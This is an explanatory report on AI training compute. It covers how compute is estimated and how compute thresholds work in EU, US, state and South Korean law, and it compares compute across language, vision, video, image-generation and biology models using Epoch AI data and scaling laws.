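# Training compute in language, image and other AI models, and why one threshold cannot cover them all

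## What training compute is and how laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model, and several laws use it to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act sets one such threshold at 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, exceeds it, having taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Meta's figure. The image generator Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, took at most about 1.7 × 10^23, far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to cover Stable Diffusion would also cover many language models far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

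Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The totals run to more than twenty digits, so people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which adds one to the exponent, so 10^25 is two orders of magnitude above 10^23, or a hundred times as much.

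FLOP, the number of operations performed, is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations a computer performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make a chip's FLOP/s the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the governance researchers Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI data centres that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, or 604,800 seconds, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a thousand of these chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. US Executive Order 14110 used both quantities, setting a threshold for training compute and a separate reporting duty for computing clusters above a certain speed, whatever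 their owners did with them.

There are two common ways to estimate a model's training compute. One is to multiply the number of chips by their running time and speed. Stable Diffusion's developers put its training at 150,000 A100-hours, which comes to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP if every chip ran at its full rated speed. Chips in real training runs fall well short of that, so the true figure is lower. The other way is to count the operations the model requires. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

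There is no agreed standard for which operations belong in the total, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of general data. They leave out trial runs and later stages such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Heim and Koessler think laws should also count only pre-training. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. Counting fine-tuning would therefore have changed most totals little, and developers would have had to remeasure a model after every adjustment. But the EU's total includes fine-tuning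 and the production of synthetic training data, and the laws of California and New York include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications.

### Kinds of model

A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, video, speech or biological sequences. A vision model analyses images, for example by classifying photographs or finding objects in them. An image generator produces images, usually from a text description. A biological sequence model learns mainly from DNA, RNA or protein sequences. These models are standalone when developers build them for one modality and not as part of a larger language model. A multimodal model handles several modalities. Most commonly, it is a language model that also reads images.

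The categories of AI models overlap. Stable Diffusion takes in text and produces pictures, so strictly speaking it is multimodal, though most people would call it an image generator. Epoch AI, the research group whose data Heim and Koessler use in their trend charts, sorts models by domain in its database and can give one model several labels. A chatbot that reads photographs may therefore count under language, vision and multimodal, and a comparison between "language" and "vision" models depends on how the analyst treats models with more than one label.

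Laws sort models in other ways, which differ from law to law. The California statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers "foundation models", which have a broad training set, general output and the ability to adapt to many distinct tasks. It mentions modality only as one of the facts that a developer must publish about a model. The EU's guidelines classify models by what they can generate. Executive Order 14110 had a special rule for models trained primarily on biological sequences. A model that had learned from both protein sequences and scientific papers, and that answered questions in English, would count as a language model by its output, but whether it also fell under the biological rule would depend on the mix of its training data.

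### Why regulators chose compute

A rule about how developers train and release a model needs a measure that is available early. Developers plan large training runs carefully because the runs are expensive, and they can estimate the compute from the design before they start. They can test what a model can do only once it exists. Outsiders can also check compute. Heim and Koessler point out that the companies renting out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because using less of it with the same methods generally produces a worse model, whereas a developer could adjust a model to score lower on a benchmark without making it much less capable.

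Compute also tracks cost, so a legislature can use a compute threshold to exempt small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. They assumed a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 and left out staff and preliminary experiments. At the same price, a run of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory or a small start-up could afford. The computation that a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold covers developers with smaller budgets over time.

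The most important and most disputed reason is that compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's error and its size, data or training compute. Error falls as compute grows, models with lower error tend to be better at practical tasks, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk, but none of these three links is tight. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms weaken the correlation further. According to estimates in the same article, they contribute as much as doubling training compute every nine months would, in both language models and image classifiers.

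Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk, so they propose using a threshold as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses it would have to notify the regulator and test the model. Most of the safeguards would then depend on the test results.

Their argument also concerns only general-purpose models, and it relies on a link between compute and capability that holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". That supports using compute to rank language models of the same generation, but it gives no reason to think that an image generator and a language model with equal training compute are equally capable or equally dangerous.

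### The thresholds in law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained the first compute threshold. Companies had to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was much lower, at 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, because of the worry that small specialised models could help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

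The EU uses two figures for training compute, which differ in legal force. The higher one is in *Article 51* of the AI Act, under which a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That presumption puts it in the Act's systemic-risk tier, where developers must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The lower figure, 10^23, comes from European Commission guidelines on how to recognise a general-purpose model, and it applies only together with a condition on the model's output. The Commission describes 10^23 as typical of a model with one billion parameters and a large training set. By the rule of six operations per parameter and token, that implies about 17 trillion tokens. Stable Diffusion's training compute is very near the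 lower figure, and exceeds it only if its chips ran at more than about 60% of their rated speed.

In the United States, state laws have replaced the revoked order. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it brought back the figure of 10^26. New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition, almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Governor Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which bring the Act into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois has since enacted its own law on frontier models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

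South Korea added a national threshold in January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists training compute above 10^26 FLOP as one criterion for the law's duties on large-scale advanced AI, alongside the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. When the law took effect, the Korean government believed no existing model qualified, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

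The US Treasury instead uses compute to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. Its rule is the most finely graded in the table, with one threshold for transactions that investors must report and two for those it forbids.

| Rule | Training compute above | What the threshold does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose AI | 10^23 | Helps to identify general-purpose models, together with a condition on output | Not binding; the duties of developers began on 2 August 2025, and fines became possible on 2 August 2026 |
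| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Creates a presumption that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk tier | In force; figure unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110, general rule | 10^26 | Required developers to notify the government and share safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, biological sequence data | 10^23 | Applied the same duties to models trained primarily on such data | Revoked in January 2025 |
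| US Treasury outbound-investment rule | 10^23; 10^24 for biological sequence data; 10^25 | Investors must report deals at the lowest figure; the rule forbids them at the other two | Took effect on 2 January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Defines a "frontier model", whose developer has duties of transparency and incident reporting | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same definition as California's | Enacted; amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
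| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | One of several criteria for extra risk-management duties | In force since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year |

None of the laws in force makes its threshold permanent. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible grounds. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend any changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Heim and Koessler attribute largely the same advantages to compute, so a replacement that lacked them would be hard to justify under the statute.

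At the end of 2026, the pressure is to lower the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that most of the company's 2026 Claude models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he concluded a threshold of 10^26 on its own may miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. California's way of counting compute would not bring these models above 10^26, because McCandlish's total already includes the training that follows pre-training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong.

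David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argues that it would burden smaller developers and says leading models use about 100 times as much compute, roughly 10^27 FLOP. His figure and McCandlish's can both be right, since McCandlish's covers only "most" Claude models and a few could be much larger. If so, the training compute of leading language models from a single year varies by more than a factor of ten, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers only some of them.

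## How much training compute differs between kinds of model

The largest training run on public record is that of Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI that also reads images. Epoch AI dates the model to July 2025 and puts its training compute at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, about 2,600 times the 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP used for the largest vision model in the same records, Google's ViT-22B of February 2023. Some of the difference comes from the 29 months between the two models, since training compute at the frontier grows every year, but language models also use far more training compute than vision models of the same age. The gap between language models and video generators is smaller, though the public figures for video are poor.

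### Language and vision models

Before 2020, neither language models nor image models consistently used the most training compute. In 2016 Google's translation system GNMT used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, three times as much as the largest vision model of that year. In 2018 an image classifier called ResNeXt-101 32x48d used 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about 18 times as much as the largest language model of that year. Late in 2019 Google released two models within three weeks of each other. T5-11B, which processes text, used 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, only 1.3 times as much as the 2.6 × 10^22 used by Noisy Student, an image classifier made with Carnegie Mellon University.

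OpenAI's GPT-3 ended this rough parity in May 2020, with 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The largest vision model of that year, ViT-Huge/14, used less compute than Noisy Student. The table below pairs the largest language and vision models of each year. The language column includes models that also accept images. The vision column includes video models but leaves out LLaVA-OV-72B, a language model with image input that Epoch AI classifies as a vision model. The last vision entry comes from *Compute-intensive models*, a table with notes on how Epoch made each estimate.

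| Year | Largest language model | FLOP | Largest vision or video model | FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Big Transformer for Back-Translation | 4.8 × 10^20 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d | 8.7 × 10^21 | 0.06 |
| 2019 | T5-11B | 3.3 × 10^22 | Noisy Student | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | ViT-Huge/14 | 4.3 × 10^21 | 72 |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B | 2.0 × 10^24 | ViT-G/14 | 5.8 × 10^22 | 34 |
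| 2022 | Minerva | 2.7 × 10^24 | CoCa | 7.3 × 10^22 | 37 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | ViT-22B | 1.9 × 10^23 | 260 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Movie Gen Video | 1.6 × 10^24 | 24 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Cosmos-1.0 Video2World | 6.2 × 10^24 | 81 |

The ratio varies widely because it compares only two models. For 2023, the pair released closest together is ViT-22B and GPT-4, which came out about a month apart. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 110 times as much as ViT-22B. Replacing GPT-4 with Inflection-2, the largest text-only model of that year, lowers the ratio to 53, and replacing it with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google released in December, raises it to 260. Any of these ratios could be called the gap in 2023, and all are far above the 2019 ratio of 1.3.

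The drop to 24 in 2024 is due to Meta's Movie Gen Video, which generates video clips rather than analysing images. The series includes only three image-analysis models later than ViT-22B, all from March and April 2023. Each took less than 8 × 10^21 FLOP, far less than ViT-22B. Developers may have lost interest in very large standalone vision models, or the series may have missed some. Epoch AI believes that standalone vision models "never caught up" and that the largest models became multimodal instead.

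The largest text-only model in the series for 2025 is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a thirty-third of Grok 4's compute. The compute used for the largest 2026 models is harder to determine. In a summary that includes data from July 2026, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but it also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the leading model of mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. David Sacks's figure for leading models is twice Grok 4's, while McCandlish's figure puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models below a fifth of Grok 4's. It is therefore unclear whether frontier compute has kept growing at the old rate or whether developers have stopped releasing the details outsiders need to estimate it.

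### Typical models and the largest ones

The largest model of a year is by definition unusual, so a gap between the largest models need not mean a gap between ordinary ones. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker used Epoch's data for 2010 to 2024 to draw box plots of the whole range of training compute for notable models in each domain. A box plot shows the middle half of a set of values as a box, with the median as a line across it and extreme values as separate points. A model counts as notable if, for example, it set a record on a recognised benchmark or more than a thousand papers have cited it.

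Many language models were high outliers in training compute, while notable vision, biology and image-generation models mostly used far less. Hooker adds that compute needs also differ within a modality. Models for computer code typically need less, and multilingual models need more for each language they cover.

The largest models, which appear as outliers in these plots, fit the yearly comparison above. The boxes, which show typical models, are harder to interpret because each one pools fifteen years in which training compute grew enormously. If most of the vision models in the data are old and most of the language models are recent, the language box will sit higher even if vision and language models from the same year used similar amounts of compute.

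Epoch AI's data for 2015 to 2017 include 18 language models, with a median training compute of about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and 17 vision models, with a median of 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP. The typical vision model of those years took about 50 times as much compute as the typical language model, even though the largest model, GNMT, was a language model. Several of the language models were experiments on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and needed very little computation.

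By 2021 and 2022 the order had reversed. The median training compute of the 58 language models from those two years is about 7.6 × 10^22, which is 26 times the median of about 2.9 × 10^21 for the 18 vision models. The largest language model used 37 times as much compute as the largest vision model. With only 18 vision models, their median could shift a good deal if a few were added or removed.

Language and vision models still overlap in training compute. Language models published in 2022 alone ranged from 1.4 × 10^17 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of about twenty million. CoCa, the largest vision model of 2021 and 2022, used almost exactly as much compute as the median language model of those years, so about half of the language models used less than CoCa.

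### Video, images, biology, robotics, games and speech

Most other kinds of model have no comparable series, but figures exist for individual models. The next table gives the largest documented example of each kind that Epoch or Hooker names. Some of the figures are firm, but others are only bounds.

| Kind of model | Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal language model | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
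| Text-only language model | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Video model for robotics and driving | Cosmos-1.0 Video2World | January 2025 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| Video generator | Movie Gen Video | October 2024 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Biological sequence model | xTrimoPGLM | By 2024 | About 6 × 10^23 |
| Vision model | ViT-22B | February 2023 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Image generator | Stable Diffusion | 2022 | At most 1.7 × 10^23 |
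| Robot-control model | OpenVLA | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Game-playing model | AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Above 10^23 |
| Speech or audio model | None named | By April 2024 | Above 10^23, below 10^25 |

Video models come closest to language models in training compute. Cosmos is a family of Nvidia models that predict how a scene will develop, so that developers can train robots and self-driving cars on simulated footage. The notes in *Compute-intensive models* put the whole family at 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on 10,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their rated speed. They then assign one fifth of that total to the model listed in the table. That share is an assumption, and if it were a third, the model would be above 10^25 FLOP. The table marks the entry as unverified.

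Some commercial video generators probably took even more compute to train. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP, and three of them generate video: OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Neither company had released the details needed for a calculation, so Epoch reasoned from the fact that Sora and Veo produced better video than Meta's Movie Gen in user comparisons and that their developers had more chips than were available to Meta's team. The list marks all three as speculative. Two Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance, were among the 22 further models that might have been above 10^25 FLOP. If the guesses about Sora and Veo are right, the largest video generators had used roughly as much training compute as GPT-4, but not necessarily as much as Grok 4.

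The documented figures for image generators are much lower. The 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP for Stable Diffusion is an upper limit because it assumes the chips ran at their full rated speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, gives 30% to 50% of rated speed as the usual range for large training runs, which lowers the figure to between 5 × 10^22 and 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The later Stable Diffusion 3 also took less than 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's ImageGPT, from 2020, took the equivalent of 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At 30% of the chip's rated speed, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/38 of the compute used for GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year.

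The biology row is the most likely to be out of date. Hooker reported in 2024 that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded 10^23 by a factor of six, and that many other biological models were within a factor of ten of that level. Larger ones have probably appeared since, but Epoch AI's mid-2025 search found no biology model above 10^25.

OpenVLA, which controls robot arms, belongs only partly in a table of separate kinds because it is built on a language model and its total includes that model's compute. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go, became the first models of any kind above 10^23 FLOP. The first language model at that level, Google's chatbot Meena, followed in January 2020. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found no later game-playing model above 10^23 FLOP.

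### Counting the models above 10^23 FLOP

In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues compiled the first full count of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. They found 81, of which 69 were language models and 5 were vision-language models. The other 7 were trained on audio, images or games, without any text. By that October, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 221 models above that threshold, including 198 language models, 30 of which also handled images.

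Between the April and October counts, the share of models that process language hardly changed, from 91% to 90%, while the share that combine language with vision rose from 6% to 14%. However, the October count almost certainly includes models whose compute is unconfirmed, which the April count left out. Epoch AI describes the 221 models in the October count as having known compute, but the same page gives 127 models with known compute and 94 more that probably exceed 10^23, which add up to 221.

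The most recent breakdown by domain is Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year*, which uses Epoch's data up to 7 March 2026. It counts a model once in every domain the model is labelled with, so Grok 4 would count under language, multimodal, vision and speech. The series is useful for following one domain over time, but readers can't add up its categories or turn them into shares.

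The language and vision series from Epoch AI put each model in one group only, and they run to September 2025. They contain 121 models above 10^23 FLOP:

| Published | Language | Language and vision | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| 2023 | 21 | 5 | 1 |
| 2024 | 30 | 13 | 2 |
| 2025, to September | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 28 | 3 |

Only two of the three vision models, ViT-22B and Movie Gen Video, are standalone, since LLaVA-OV-72B also handles language. Models that combine language and vision made up 19% of the total in 2023 and 40% in 2025. These series leave out image generators, speech, biology and games, so they cannot replace the 2024 counts. They do suggest that standalone vision models did not become more common at this scale as training became cheaper.

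The number of models above 10^23 also depends on how many of each kind people build. *70 Years of AI*, an analysis of AI models published between 1950 and 2025, found that language models had the largest share in every year of the surge after 2017, with meaningful numbers of biology, vision and multimodal models from 2020 on. Language models would therefore lead the count even if every kind of model had the same distribution of compute. But their larger numbers are unlikely to explain all of a nine-to-one lead, and the differences between medians and between the largest models also suggest that language models tend to use more compute.

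### How far the figures can be trusted

Few developers publish their training compute. Epoch AI uses the developer's figure where there is one, and otherwise estimates compute from the number of operations or the chip time. If it lacks the details for that, it may infer compute from benchmark scores. It gives each record one of three labels. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 30. These are 90% intervals, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one record in ten.

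Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on language models whose training compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which the method estimated at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Image and video generators have no common benchmarks, so the method can't be tested on them.

Revisions to the estimates also indicate how large the error may be. The list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives GPT-4.5 as 6.4 × 10^25, while the language and vision series gives 2.1 × 10^26, more than three times as much. Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26 in one and 3.5 × 10^26 in the other. The largest disagreement is over Movie Gen Video, the main documented case in video. The series gives it 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI's discussion of Sora and Veo gives a figure slightly under 10^25, about six times higher.

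Errors of this size are too small to account for the gap in training compute between language models and vision models. Meta's published figure for Llama 3.1 405B is 200 times the estimate for ViT-22B. If the estimate for ViT-22B were ten times too low, the ratio would still be 20. The figure for GPT-4 is less certain. *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, but even the lower end is 43 times the figure for ViT-22B. For the 2019 models T5-11B and Noisy Student, however, the estimates differ by much less than the margin of error, so these data cannot show which took more compute.

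The comparison comes out differently for video. Llama 3.1 405B took 24 times as much compute as Movie Gen Video by the lower estimate of Movie Gen Video's compute, and only about four times as much by the higher one. Sora or Veo 3 quite possibly took several times 10^25 FLOP, which would put them level with Llama. Only the very largest language models, such as Grok 4, clearly took more compute than video models, and even that assumes that Google and OpenAI did not use far more on video than outsiders have guessed.

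These figures understate the training compute of language models because they leave out fine-tuning. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate field, which it has filled in for only 260 of its 3,731 models. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning added about 13% to the compute of the base model. Including fine-tuning would slightly widen the gap between language and vision models if, as seems likely, developers of standalone vision models do less of it.

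Missing compute estimates are a more serious problem than imprecise ones. The charts in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* show only models with a compute estimate. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues separately listed 86 models that might exceed 10^23 FLOP but whose developers had not released enough detail to confirm it. More of these than of the confirmed models generated images or video or controlled robots. The makers of commercial image and video generators such as Midjourney typically publish no training details, so a count of confirmed models leaves out many of the most important non-language models.

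Only 23 of the 221 models in the October 2024 count were something other than language models. If the count includes the 94 unconfirmed models, then at most 23 of those were not language models, and language models would still be the majority with every suspected case from the search included.

The search probably favoured language models, though. Rahman and colleagues checked benchmarks from many fields but also relied on several chatbot leaderboards. They dropped unconfirmed models with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion pieces of training data, limits they had derived from the models with known compute, most of which process language. They would have dropped an unconfirmed image generator with 2 billion parameters even if its training run had been very long. Small models of every kind are also under-represented because, as Epoch AI notes, models with less compute are less likely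 to be notable or publicly documented. The medians for 2021 and 2022 therefore describe well-known models and are too high for models in general.

The evidence on the largest image generators is weaker than the evidence on counts. Epoch AI found none trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, partly by assuming that image generators released within a year of Stable Diffusion 3, but with worse results, had used less compute than it did. Epoch AI also pointed to Recraft V3, which was near the top of the image leaderboards in mid-2025 although its developer probably could not afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Recraft V3 is good evidence that a leading image generator did not need that much compute, but much weaker evidence of how much Google or OpenAI, which have far more chips, used.

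The size of the gap depends on what counts as a separate kind of model. By label alone, the largest speech model is Grok 4, and the largest image-generation model in the language and vision series is GPT-4 Turbo, at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Some of the 69 language models in the April 2024 count predict protein sequences and could equally have been counted as biology models. Galactica, a Meta model trained on scientific text, is labeled as both language and biology. The gap exists only for standalone models and disappears when models are grouped by everything they can do.

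## Why language models use more compute

Training compute depends mainly on the size of a model and the amount of data it processes, and the largest language models exceed the largest vision models in both. Llama 3.1 405B has 19 times as many parameters as ViT-22B and processed about five times as many tokens, so it took roughly a hundred times as much compute. Epoch AI's figures give a ratio of 200, but they probably understate ViT-22B's compute by half. The best-supported reasons for the gap are that familiar image tasks gain little from larger models and that developers now train vision as part of language models. A shortage of useful images and weaker commercial returns may also contribute, but less evidence supports them.

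### Counting the operations

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, counting repeated tokens each time they are used.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction by multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer, it calculates both how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the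 backward pass adds four, for a total of six.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to the reference page *Compute FLOPs*. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 120 times as much, with only 2.3 times as many parameters. Most of the increase came from training on 52 times as many tokens.

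The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter once per token. Some language models send each token through only a few of their parts, known as experts, so N should include only the parameters that each token uses. Convolutional networks, an older design for images, apply the same small set of parameters at every position in an image. Each parameter therefore takes part in many operations, and 6ND is far too low. Epoch AI suggests counting a network's connections instead of its parameters.

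### From images to tokens

A vision transformer (ViT) uses the same basic design as a language model, so the formula works for it once the image has been turned into a series of tokens. The model cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 16 rows of 16 squares, each 14 × 14 pixels, and treats each of the 256 squares as one token.

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives figures that can be used to check the formula on images. Its largest model, ViT-G/14, has 1.843 billion parameters and splits each image into 256 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, a forward pass on one image should take 2 × (1.843 × 10^9) × 256, or 944 billion operations. The paper lists 965 billion, about 2% more. The difference probably comes from attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, because part of its compute depends on the number of tokens and not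 on the number of parameters.

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures needed for the same calculation on ViT-22B. The model has 21.743 billion parameters. It was trained for 177,000 steps with about 65,000 images in each, or 11.5 billion images in total, which is roughly three passes through a collection of 4 billion. At 256 tokens per image, that is 2.9 trillion tokens, and 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

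Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models* gives a figure of 1.93 × 10^23, half as much. The difference seems to come from the meaning of "core". Djolonga and colleagues report that training ran at 1,150 tokens per second per core on Google's TPU v4 chips, at 54.9% of the chips' peak speed. According to Google Cloud's *TPU v4*, each chip has two processing units called TensorCores and a peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second. If a core is one TensorCore, with half the chip's peak speed, these numbers give Epoch AI's figure.

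But that reading is physically impossible. Each token takes 6 × 21.743 billion operations, so 1,150 tokens per second require 150 trillion operations per second. That is 109% of a single TensorCore's peak speed but 55% of the whole chip's, which is almost exactly the share Djolonga and colleagues report. Google Cloud has also described the TPU v4 as having "a single logical core". The higher figure of 3.8 × 10^23 is therefore very likely correct.

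Doubling the estimate for ViT-22B halves the ratios between it and the language models, so GPT-4 took about 55 times as much compute instead of 110 times, which is still a large gap. The correction also puts ViT-22B's compute slightly above that of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released nearly three years earlier. ViT-22B had an eighth of GPT-3's parameters but processed ten times as many tokens.

### Estimating compute from chip time

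Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, but many developers of image generators do not publish enough detail. The alternative is to multiply four numbers:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* confirms the 150,000 hours on A100 chips. If the chips reach 30% of their peak speed in practice, the calculation is 150,000 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.3, which gives 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The 3,600 converts hours to seconds, and 3.12 × 10^14 is the peak speed of an A100 in FLOP per second. Stable Diffusion's main component is a convolutional network, so 6ND would give a much worse estimate.

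The figure of 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP leaves out the part of Stable Diffusion that reads the user's text description. CompVis took this part from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, and did not train it further. Epoch AI counts ready-made components towards a model's total. It estimates that a version of CLIP took 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and adding this brings Stable Diffusion's total to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

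Stable Diffusion also saved compute by working on compressed images. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. A separate network compresses it to a grid of 64 × 64 positions with four numbers each, or 16,384 in all. The image generator learns from this version, which is 48 times smaller.

The model card lists four successive versions of Stable Diffusion 1. Training the last took about 1.17 million steps of 2,048 images each, or 2.4 billion images. If the 150,000 hours refer to that version, training it took about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per image, compared with 3.3 × 10^13 for ViT-22B. The two models therefore differ more in the number of images than in compute per image, since ViT-22B processed nearly five times as many images.

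### What extra compute buys

Scaling laws help explain why developers stopped where they did. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) compared several kinds of data using one basic design, a transformer that predicts the next token, whether the token stands for part of a word, an image or a video. The paper varied model size and training compute and measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. For text, it used the results of GPT-3.

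The fitted formula is L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α, where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. L∞ is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove because the data are partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, ten times as much compute removes 21% of the loss above the floor.

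The table gives their fitted values. The last column applies their formulas to an increase in compute from 8.6 × 10^19 to 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Data | Exponent α | Floor L∞ | Fall in total loss from 100 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.048 | None fitted | 20% |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 3.13 | 0.6% |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 2.64 | 1.1% |
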